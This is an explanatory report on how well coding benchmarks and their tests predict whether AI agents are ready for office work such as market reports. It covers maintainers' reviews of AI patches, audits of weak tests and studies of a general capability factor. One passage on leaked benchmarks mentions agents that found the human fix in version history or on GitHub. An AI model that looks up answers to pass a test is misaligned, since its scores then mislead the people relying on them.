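# Coding benchmark scores and readiness for office work

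## Coding tests, office work and readiness for deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many well-known benchmarks consist of programming tasks. Companies thinking of buying an AI system, however, usually want to know whether its reports, spreadsheets and analyses are good enough for production, meaning real work where colleagues, customers or other software rely on the output.

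*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark built from companies' own requests, also surveyed 27 firms that make AI products. After changing the model or its instructions, 63% of the firms had low confidence that the new version was better. All 27 had ties to one start-up accelerator, so the share may differ among other firms.

These systems are mostly agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps. It looks at a file, a web page or a program, takes an action, looks at the result and continues from there. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies the instructions and tools and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds, and each can run models from several companies. The same model can do noticeably better in one scaffold than in another, so an agent's score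 measures the model and scaffold together.

### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the coding benchmark *SWE-bench* from the public history of open-source software. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users of a program can file an "issue", typically a bug report or a feature request. A developer with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. A test here is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The researchers ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294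 tasks.

One of them comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation for other software. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension called napoleon formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on, and had included the code that seemed to be at fault and examples that reproduced the error. Jimenez and colleagues gave this report to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such work, along with the files that the human developer had changed in the real fix. The input ran to 1,558 lines. This was easier than the full task, in which the system has the entire codebase, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and must work out where to make the change. SWE-Llama returned a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add.

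The scoring program then applied the patch to the codebase and ran the tests. SWE-Llama had edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on, whereas the human developer's version checked the setting first. One of the project's tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the correct text. The patch failed that test, so SWE-Llama failed the task.

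A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes. Some of the tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that what worked before still works. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit. People exercised their judgement earlier, when a developer wrote the tests and the maintainers accepted them. Nobody reads the code during grading, which takes little more than computer time and applies the same standard to every system. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code.

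### From a business plan to a market report

Office work seldom starts with anything as definite as a failing test. Suppose an investor receives a start-up's business plan and asks a colleague in writing to look into the company's market before they meet the company. The request doesn't list what to cover, but both of them probably have a fair idea of what it means.

Lu and colleagues include a tidier version of this job in their benchmark. They give the agent an eight-section report template and the business plan as a PDF, then ask it to act as a senior industry analyst and write an investment-grade report on the start-up's segment of the market. Among other things, the agent must define the industry, estimate the market's size, describe the products and types of customer, set numerical thresholds for success, write case studies of three or four competitors, and examine the technology, including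 patents and the prospects for selling it.

The market estimate alone requires several linked decisions. The agent first has to decide which industry the start-up is in. Lu and colleagues point out that a mistake here carries through to the market size, the choice of comparable companies and the analysis of competitors. Analysts commonly give three figures for market size, each a part of the one before. The total addressable market is everything buyers could spend on this kind of product. The serviceable addressable market is the portion that the company's product and reach allow it to serve, and the serviceable obtainable market is the portion it can realistically win. The template requires the agent to estimate the market both top-down, from industry totals, and bottom-up, typically from the number of likely customers and what each would pay. Founders write business plans to attract money,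 so the plan is a doubtful guide to the size of its own market. If the agent consults other sources, it has to choose between conflicting ones.

The agent hands over a file within 20 minutes. This file is the deliverable, a finished report, workbook or set of slides that somebody else will use. The investor might copy the market size into a memo, compare the report with others on the same template, and use it to decide whether to meet the founders.

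The business plan has no set of tests, so Lu and colleagues grade it with a rubric, a list of points that a good deliverable should satisfy, often with more weight on some points than on others. They developed their rubrics with people from the relevant trades. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, then assesses the report's completeness, depth, accuracy and fit with the template.

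| | Sphinx bug fix | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| How full the specification is | A detailed bug report; tests settle what counts as fixed | A template fixes the form; the choice of industry, sources and emphasis is open |
| What goes in | Issue text and a codebase | A business plan, a template and any market data the agent finds |
| What comes out | A patch; human fixes in SWE-bench average 33 changed lines | A report in eight sections |
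| Who decides that it is good | The project's tests, automatically | In an office, the reader; in the benchmark, an LLM judge with a rubric |

Lu and colleagues argue that research benchmarks select for following precise instructions and producing short outputs, while production work requires tolerance of ambiguity, trade-specific judgement and long documents. The distinction is less clear in their own benchmark. In 20 of its 94 tasks, the agent picks from a catalogue of 2,000 the cheapest set of electronic boards that meets a buyer's requirements, and a script compares the cost with a known best answer. This is procurement work, but it is nearly as easy to check as a bug fix. Programming tasks can also be unclear. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) recounts that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later issued a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, SWE-bench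 Verified, partly because some of the original issues were vague. So the trade matters less than whether someone can write a conclusive check beforehand, which nobody can fully do for a market report.

A system is ready for production in a given job if people can rely on its output after whatever checking the job allows. Readiness therefore depends on the job as much as on the system. A market report with two wrong figures may be good enough for an analyst who traces every number to its source, but not for a partner who forwards it to a client unread.

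### How benchmark tasks compare with the work people do

To measure how much of people's work existing benchmarks cover, researchers need a common way to describe tasks as different as fixing bugs and writing market reports. Most use O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It records the skills, knowledge and work activities for each occupation, and its original uses include career guidance and writing job descriptions, according to O\*NET OnLine's *OnLine Overview*. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, by the count in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026).

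In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used O\*NET to compare 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. They built two classification trees. One sorts work by domain, from 23 broad job families down to occupations and their individual tasks. The other sorts it by skill, from four general categories down to 41 activities such as "getting information". They then used GPT-5, a language model, to assign each benchmark task to every branch that fitted its description. For instance, a task about checking how a company had categorised its expenses went under both "business and financial operations" and "office and administrative support".

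GPT-5 read 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues drew tasks from the large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered, which left about 300 tasks from most of these benchmarks. On a sample of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. One task can belong to several domains, so the domain counts add up to more than the number of tasks, and the paper gives its shares out of 19,179 examples.

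*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* assigns 8,622 of these tasks, or 45%, to computing and mathematics, and 3,186 to office and administrative support. Wang and colleagues describe the computing tasks as mainly programming. The category probably covers somewhat more than programming, since only a quarter of the sampled tasks come from benchmarks that they class as software engineering. The annotation also left room for doubt, since "build a music recommendation system" could count as media work or as computing.

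Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, but the share is 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The bureau's figure was the same for May 2024, the year of the data that Wang and colleagues used. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* describes their chart as showing 5.2 million computing workers, which is consistent with the lower figure. The 7.6% may be a share of computer-based work only. Measured against the official share, the benchmarks lean towards computing more than twice as heavily as the paper concludes.

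Few benchmarks cover the other kinds of work that people do largely at a computer. Wang and colleagues had a language model label each O\*NET task as digital or physical, then weighted the results by employment and pay.

| Domain | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US employment, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
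| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The first two columns are from Wang and colleagues, and the last is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The management figure is uncertain because the chart in the same paper shows 676 management examples, which would be 3.5% of the total. Even at 3.5%, management's share of benchmark examples would be about half its share of jobs. Legal work is a small field, and it is underrepresented relative to its importance and pay more than to the number of people it employs.

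Even digital work may be less suited to AI than it seems. *Who Counts as Exposed?* cautions that a task that reads as suitable may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction or exact execution. Much of management is dealing with people, which is the part of the skill tree that the benchmarks cover least. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, two activities that make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by how important the activity is to it. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with others, and The Decoder notes that none involves guiding and motivating subordinates. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks, not only those for agents, by O\*NET's 41 work activities and finds none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. It finds only two for "developing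 objectives and strategies", including the bar exam.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Benchmark builders favour domains where tasks are easy to state in words and results are easy to verify. For SWE-bench, GitHub supplied the problems, solutions and tests together, and the researchers could filter 90,000 pull requests largely by machine. A market report comes with no such tests, so experts must define what a good one contains before anyone can grade it.

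Wang and colleagues concede that the focus on code has some merit. People use software in almost every line of work, so an agent that becomes better at programming may speed up other work too. For example, it can write a script to clean a customer list or build the model behind a market estimate. But they caution that general programming benchmarks do not fully capture what is specific to each field. In the market report, programming skill would help more with the arithmetic of the bottom-up estimate than with deciding which industry the start-up is in.

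## What a pass on a coding test shows

Before merging a patch, a project's maintainers want it to pass the tests, but they also want readable code that follows their conventions and doesn't break parts of the program that the tests don't cover. A score of 60% on SWE-bench therefore doesn't show that a system can deal with 60% of a project's bug reports. For code, at least, researchers can measure how many passing patches are good enough to merge by asking the maintainers.

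### Test passes and maintainers' decisions

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers about patches written by AI models. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of the benchmark, which has 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a tool for testing Python code. These three projects account for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from tests that the research group Epoch AI had already run on five models: four versions of Anthropic's Claude, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

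The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that had failed, and used the 31 that had failed to check this. Those 31 covered 27 tasks, and a valid fix had failed the tests in only one.

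Reviewers also differ in taste, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted a patch on roughly 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would refuse about half of passing patches.

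The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected human patches more or less by chance. METR's data offer some support for this, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, and apparently objected only to the last details. When METR counted every test-passing patch with such a rating as a success, the models' scores were still about half their scores on the tests alone.

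Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards. Other patches passed every test but broke something else in the program or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, against 51 for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of its additional passing patches worked but were badly written. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, but its code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models'. So two models with nearly equal scores could leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of work.

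METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, and the issues were old, so they may have recognised some of the human fixes. They were also more lenient than usual in one respect, because METR told them to ignore missing tests, which a project would normally require. The study covers a single benchmark and scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance appeared in all three projects. METR is less sure that the gap is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference is barely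 larger than the margin of error if only the best model of each period is counted.

Missing tests were the most common fault in a smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as is. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core function wrong. Still, a patch that fails review can be a useful start. The researchers guessed that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the average task. Four patches is a very small sample, and both projects have high standards.

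### Newer models, and what happens after the merge

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing since OpenAI published it in 2024. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 because, according to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests were flawed and material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data. A model may therefore pass partly from memory. It may also look up the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that found the later fix in a project's version history, and METR discarded several runs in 2025 because the agent had come across the human solution on GitHub. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leakage and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

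The closest equivalent to METR's exercise for current models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the first version, and each defined what "mergeable" means in their own project. FrontierCode grades each patch against a weighted list of criteria, and a patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker gets zero, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also explains.

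In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest listed score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are average scores on the criteria, not shares of patches accepted, and Cognition chose challenging tasks, so they can't be compared with METR's numbers. Comparing them with scores on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, is more informative. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 were all within eight points of Opus 5.5 on 1.1, but 17 to 21 points behind on 2.0. Cognition had both tightened the criteria and enlarged the tasks, so it is hard to say which change widened the gap.

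Code changes may need fixing even after a maintainer approves them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 changes by five coding agents after popular open-source projects merged them. The odds that such a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for human changes merged in the same projects over the same period. In about 70% of cases the same agent made the fix, so people didn't necessarily have to do it by hand.

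Faults can also build up as an agent makes successive changes to a program. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks on the same program. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the human developers' versions. The difference was 14 points when all the earlier tests had to pass as well. Two-thirds of the programs that the agents had already changed failed some earlier test before the next task began. SWE-bench gives the agent a fresh, human-written codebase for every task, so its score can't measure this buildup.

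### What the work requires and what the score checks

Few companies can hire a panel of maintainers to check a benchmark. Reading the task and the grading code side by side is cheaper. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page, four-field record for doing this, and illustrates it with a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from the company Mercor. The agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users, users.csv, to a dated folder in a local imitation of Amazon's S3 storage service.

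| Field | What it records | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work that the benchmark stands for | Carrying out a set procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role that the agent gets, and the point in the workflow where it starts | The file, login details and a running storage service; the task ends before deployment |
| Required work product | What the work must leave for the next person or system | A working script, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
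| Evaluated result | The part of that product which the score checks | The script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

For the activity field, Hua and colleagues condensed O\*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of work, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. These are broader than a task but narrower than an occupation. Two tasks can share an activity and still call for different products. One analysis might produce a single number, and another a memo that must include its sources and calculations so that a colleague can check it.

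Comparing the product a task requires with the result the benchmark evaluates shows which requirements the benchmark doesn't check. For each of these, Hua and colleagues ask where the requirement comes from. If it appears in the task's materials or the benchmark's own claims, the omission is an evaluation gap, and the benchmark's makers should either add a check or claim less for the score. If it comes only from knowing how such work usually continues, it marks a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the benchmark claims, but it doesn't support conclusions about the wider job.

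Hua and colleagues illustrate a scope boundary with a task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The model has to build a tool for assessing the risk posed by applicants for federal grants. In a real grants office, somebody would have to sign the tool off and archive it. Neither step appears in the task or the benchmark, so a good score is good evidence about the tool, but not about running a grants process.

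The same rule helps classify METR's rejections. The task in SWE-bench is to write a patch that resolves the reported issue, so a patch that passes without resolving it shows an evaluation gap. Matching the maintainers' preferred style isn't part of the task, so a rejection for style seems to mark a scope boundary, and the error lies with readers who treat the score as a rate of mergeable patches.

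The upload task's instructions require the agent to upload users.csv, but none of the six tests compares the stored rows with the file. To see whether this matters, Hua and colleagues ran the benchmark's reference solution and three versions they had deliberately spoiled. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the last scrambled every email address. All four scripts passed all six tests. The researchers then added one check that compares the uploaded rows with users.csv. The reference solution passed it, and the three spoiled scripts failed.

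A customer list with scrambled addresses would pass this benchmark, even though nobody could use it to send the next mailing. Fixing this was easy. It took one extra check and no change to the task, because the right answer was already in the source file.

Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of APEX-SWE, which deals with connecting different services. They checked whether each task's tests compare the main deliverable with the source that determines its contents. The tests do so completely in 12 tasks, partly in 10 and not at all in three. In the other 13 tasks, a deliverable could therefore contain wrong data and still pass every test. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21. After they settled the rest and clarified the definitions, a third researcher agreed on all 25.

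The omissions are mostly in tasks that produce collections of records. Ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value, such as one ticket copied from one system to another, while 11 of the other 13 produce collections. In one of these, the script should archive tickets from a help-desk system. Hua and colleagues wrote a script that passed all 14 tests, although it never contacts the system, uploads a table with headings but no rows, and reports that it has archived zero tickets. In another task, the tests check that customers' "health scores" agree with the order counts in the same report, but not that the counts agree with the order records, so a report could be consistent and still wrong throughout. Most office deliverables are collections in this sense, since a workbook or market report contains many figures taken from other sources.

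The audit is limited evidence about AI systems. Hua and colleagues ran spoiled scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the other 11 from the test code. They wrote the scripts themselves, so the audit shows that wrong data can pass but doesn't show how often an agent has passed with wrong data. It also covers only one part of one benchmark.

### Six failures that coding benchmarks are supposed to miss

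Lu and colleagues make a broader claim. From the failures on AlphaEval they identify six types that they call "invisible to coding benchmarks".

| Type of failure | Example in AlphaEval | On a typical coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade dependency failure | The agent picks the wrong first day for a clinical trial, and every later visit date is wrong | Can occur; often makes the tests fail |
| Subjective judgement collapse | The agent reads qualifications off a CV but can't infer leadership or motivation | Hardly arises |
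| Information retrieval failure | The agent reports an old funding round as the latest one | Hardly arises |
| Cross-section inconsistency | A report puts the total market at $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another | Can occur; mostly unscored |
| Constraint misinterpretation | The agent meets the stated goal of a purchase but breaks an unstated rule | Can occur; often unscored |
| Format compliance failure | The analysis is reasonable, but the next user or program can't use the file | Can occur; partly scored |

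The first two columns follow Lu and colleagues; the last is an assessment based on how coding tests work. Lu and colleagues reason that these failures depend on knowledge of a trade, subjective judgement, reasoning across several documents and ambiguous constraints. They draw the failure types from about 130 sets of results on their own benchmark. They did not search coding benchmarks for the same failures, and argue instead from the nature of the work. "Invisible" could therefore mean either that a coding task never creates the situation in which the failure occurs, or that the failure occurs but isn't scored.

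Judging people and researching current events belong to the first group. SWE-bench has no tasks like choosing six interns from 24 CVs or finding out which start-ups have gone bankrupt. A coding agent searches for information, but mainly in a codebase it already has. Extra checks on a bug fix wouldn't reveal much about either ability, so a company that cares about these abilities needs different tasks to test them.

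Software can contain contradictions. A developer may change what a function does and leave the old description in the manual. Tests run the code but usually don't check the manual, so they would miss the contradiction. Tests catch some formatting faults and miss others. Three of the four passing patches in METR's 2025 study had formatting or similar faults that the tests hadn't caught. But coding tests often check the format of output closely when another program has to read it. The tests for the upload task in APEX-SWE checked the file's format but not its contents.

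Lu and colleagues use constraint misinterpretation to cover two different problems. The first is failing to follow constraints. Codebases are full of unwritten rules, and Cognition reports from its work on Devin that models struggle to "respect unstated constraints". In their discussion of procurement, Lu and colleagues write that coding benchmarks test constraint satisfaction "only superficially", which is a weaker claim than saying the benchmarks can't detect this problem at all. The second is that agents invented a solution when a buyer's requirements contradicted one another. SWE-bench can't elicit that behaviour, because every task in it has a known solution.

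Cascading errors are the least hidden kind. If a programmer misreads a date format at the start, the later calculations go wrong and a decent test fails. But the pass rate doesn't show the cause, because one early slip and ten unrelated mistakes both count as one failed task.

In 11 of AlphaEval's 94 tasks, the agent builds or modifies an app from a detailed description. Lu and colleagues found apps that worked but lacked specified details such as swipe gestures and animation timing. METR's maintainers ran into much the same problem of working code that doesn't match the request. The problem seems to depend more on what the tests check than on whether the job is programming.

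How common each failure is also matters to anyone choosing a system. Lu and colleagues give rough shares for different kinds of retrieval failure, such as 35% for searches that found the right field but not the specific papers required. They give no frequency for contradictions between sections or for format failures. A company can use the paper to identify these two problems as ones to check for, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

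## Whether a high coding score predicts good office work

A coding benchmark contains no office tasks, but it could still help a company choose a system for office work if models with higher coding scores also tend to produce better reports and spreadsheets. There are good reasons to expect that they do.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of 17 benchmarks, using the models that both had in common. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as a coding test and a maths or reasoning test.

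Agents also do a good deal of office work by writing code. In a document-editing experiment, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*) found that GPT 5.4 made 45% of its edits by running code, compared with 10% for the older GPT 4.1. An agent fixing a bug in a large codebase also has to find the relevant material among thousands of files and keep to a goal over many steps, as does an agent writing a market report.

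Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single "general factor". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. Likewise, a strong general factor among AI models would show that models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, but not that any of them can do a particular job.

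### How researchers estimate general capability

Nobody can measure general capability directly, so researchers infer it from benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

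The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to make the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Researchers can use the scale to compare two models even if they never took the same test.

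Summarizing each model's results on 38 benchmarks as one number works fairly well. That number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 85% of the variation in METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long people need to do them. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted the time horizon less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have, though this may partly be chance because fewer models had results on both measures. Even so, the index's predictive power isn't evidence that a single coding score can predict the same things.

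The exceptions also matter to a buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. If so, a model that specialises in code will be worse at other work than its coding score suggests.

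In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 openly available AI models on six benchmarks. In the statistical model they preferred, the chance of a correct answer depends on the question's difficulty, a general factor and a second factor specific to that benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with the AI model's size, but most of the specific factors barely changed. The specific factor for following instructions depended mainly on how developers had tuned the AI model.

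Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who submitted the model. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. A company usually chooses among the top few models, where the ranking is least reliable. However, none of the six benchmarks tests coding or office work, so the study is better evidence for a general factor than for a link between coding and office work.

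Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after general capability is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible. The first sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

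The Agent Company, a set of tasks in a simulated workplace, has the largest positive weight in the second component. Other tests of operating a computer also have positive weights, while video understanding and very hard mathematics have negative ones. Claude models had the highest values on this component, and GPT-5 had one of the lowest. Two models with the same general capability could therefore perform differently on workplace tasks. SWE-bench Verified isn't among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights, so a score on it would be of little use in predicting this difference. However, the component is only borderline distinguishable from chance, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

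Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so whatever makes a model better at coding also makes it better at writing reports. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one. In a contingent world, a coding score predicts office work only as long as developers keep investing in both.

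One way to check whether a higher benchmark score reflects broader ability is to train models for a single kind of task and see what else improves. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that others had tuned to resolve issues like those in SWE-bench. The tests were three other kinds of task in Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. After tuning, 18 of the 28 scores were lower and 10 were higher. OpenHands LM 32B improved from 7% to 37.2% on SWE-bench, but its score for repairing broken Django functions fell from 47.4% to 13.9%, partly because it sometimes ignored the instructions about output.

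If such training doesn't carry over to other tasks in the same codebase, it is unlikely to carry over to spreadsheets. But these were small open models, and the leading developers train on a much broader mix of tasks. Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks distinguish strong models from much weaker ones, but they object to using a single leaderboard to choose between models with similar scores.

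### Whether tests of paid work measure something separate

Some leaderboards now include "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. If these benchmarks only measure general capability, a company could ignore them and look at any good overall score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether they measure anything more, using results that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Zhu set the hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before analysing the data.

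The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic: OpenAI's GDPval, two benchmarks of conversational agents from the τ-Bench family, and Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts and following instructions. The main tests used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

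In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Zhu scaled the 12 benchmarks so that each contributed one unit of variation. The largest dimension captured 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79%. To decide how many more dimensions to keep, Zhu compared each with what random data of the same shape would produce. The second dimension captured 0.91 units, well below the 1.57 needed to rule out chance. Only the first dimension passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure anything separate from the other benchmarks.

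In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other 11, first using a simple average and then using three factors estimated from them. The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors accounted for 81%. Mean squared error was 0.037 units lower with the three factors, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. One overall score therefore misses some information about the economic benchmarks.

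The two results conflict less than they seem to. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect only a large dimension, but the predictive test can detect a small improvement. The improvement is also less certain than its interval suggests, because it appeared with linear methods, which made the best predictions, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

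An average that accounts for 77% of the variation strongly supports a general factor. It gives weaker support for using a coding score to predict office work, because the average always included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test. Terminal-Bench also tests much the same skills as coding benchmarks, so the study doesn't compare coding with office work. The closest it comes is an exploratory three-factor analysis, in which Terminal-Bench and GDPval depended most heavily on the same factor. That fits the idea that agents do professional work partly through code, but none of Zhu's criteria justified keeping three factors.

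Benchmarks agree partly because models improve over time. Newer models beat older ones on nearly everything, so a comparison across several years produces high correlations. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, this factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the fall included zero. A company choosing between models released in the same season can't assume that the correlations will be as high.

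### Editing code and editing other documents

Laban and colleagues compared programming with other work more directly by giving models similar editing tasks on 52 kinds of text document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes, fiction and music notation. They call the benchmark DELEGATE-52 because it simulates a person delegating a series of edits without checking each one.

Laban and colleagues paired each editing instruction with another that reverses it, so nobody had to prepare a correct answer for every edit. For instance, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each type of document has its own program to measure how much of the content survived. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score,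 and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

Each simulation had ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. The documents were a few pages long and came with other files on related subjects that the model didn't need. By the end, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, so they lost about 25% on average.

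Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a type of document if its score is still at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only one of the 52 domains in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 reaching that score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in only 11 domains. The 17 models that were ready in Python must include at least one that scored below 20% across all domains and at least one that scored above 70%. A buyer who looked only at the Python results couldn't have told them apart. Harder programming tasks would distinguish them better, and programming isn't always the easiest work for an agent. In AlphaEval, software tasks ranked in the middle of the six domains by score.

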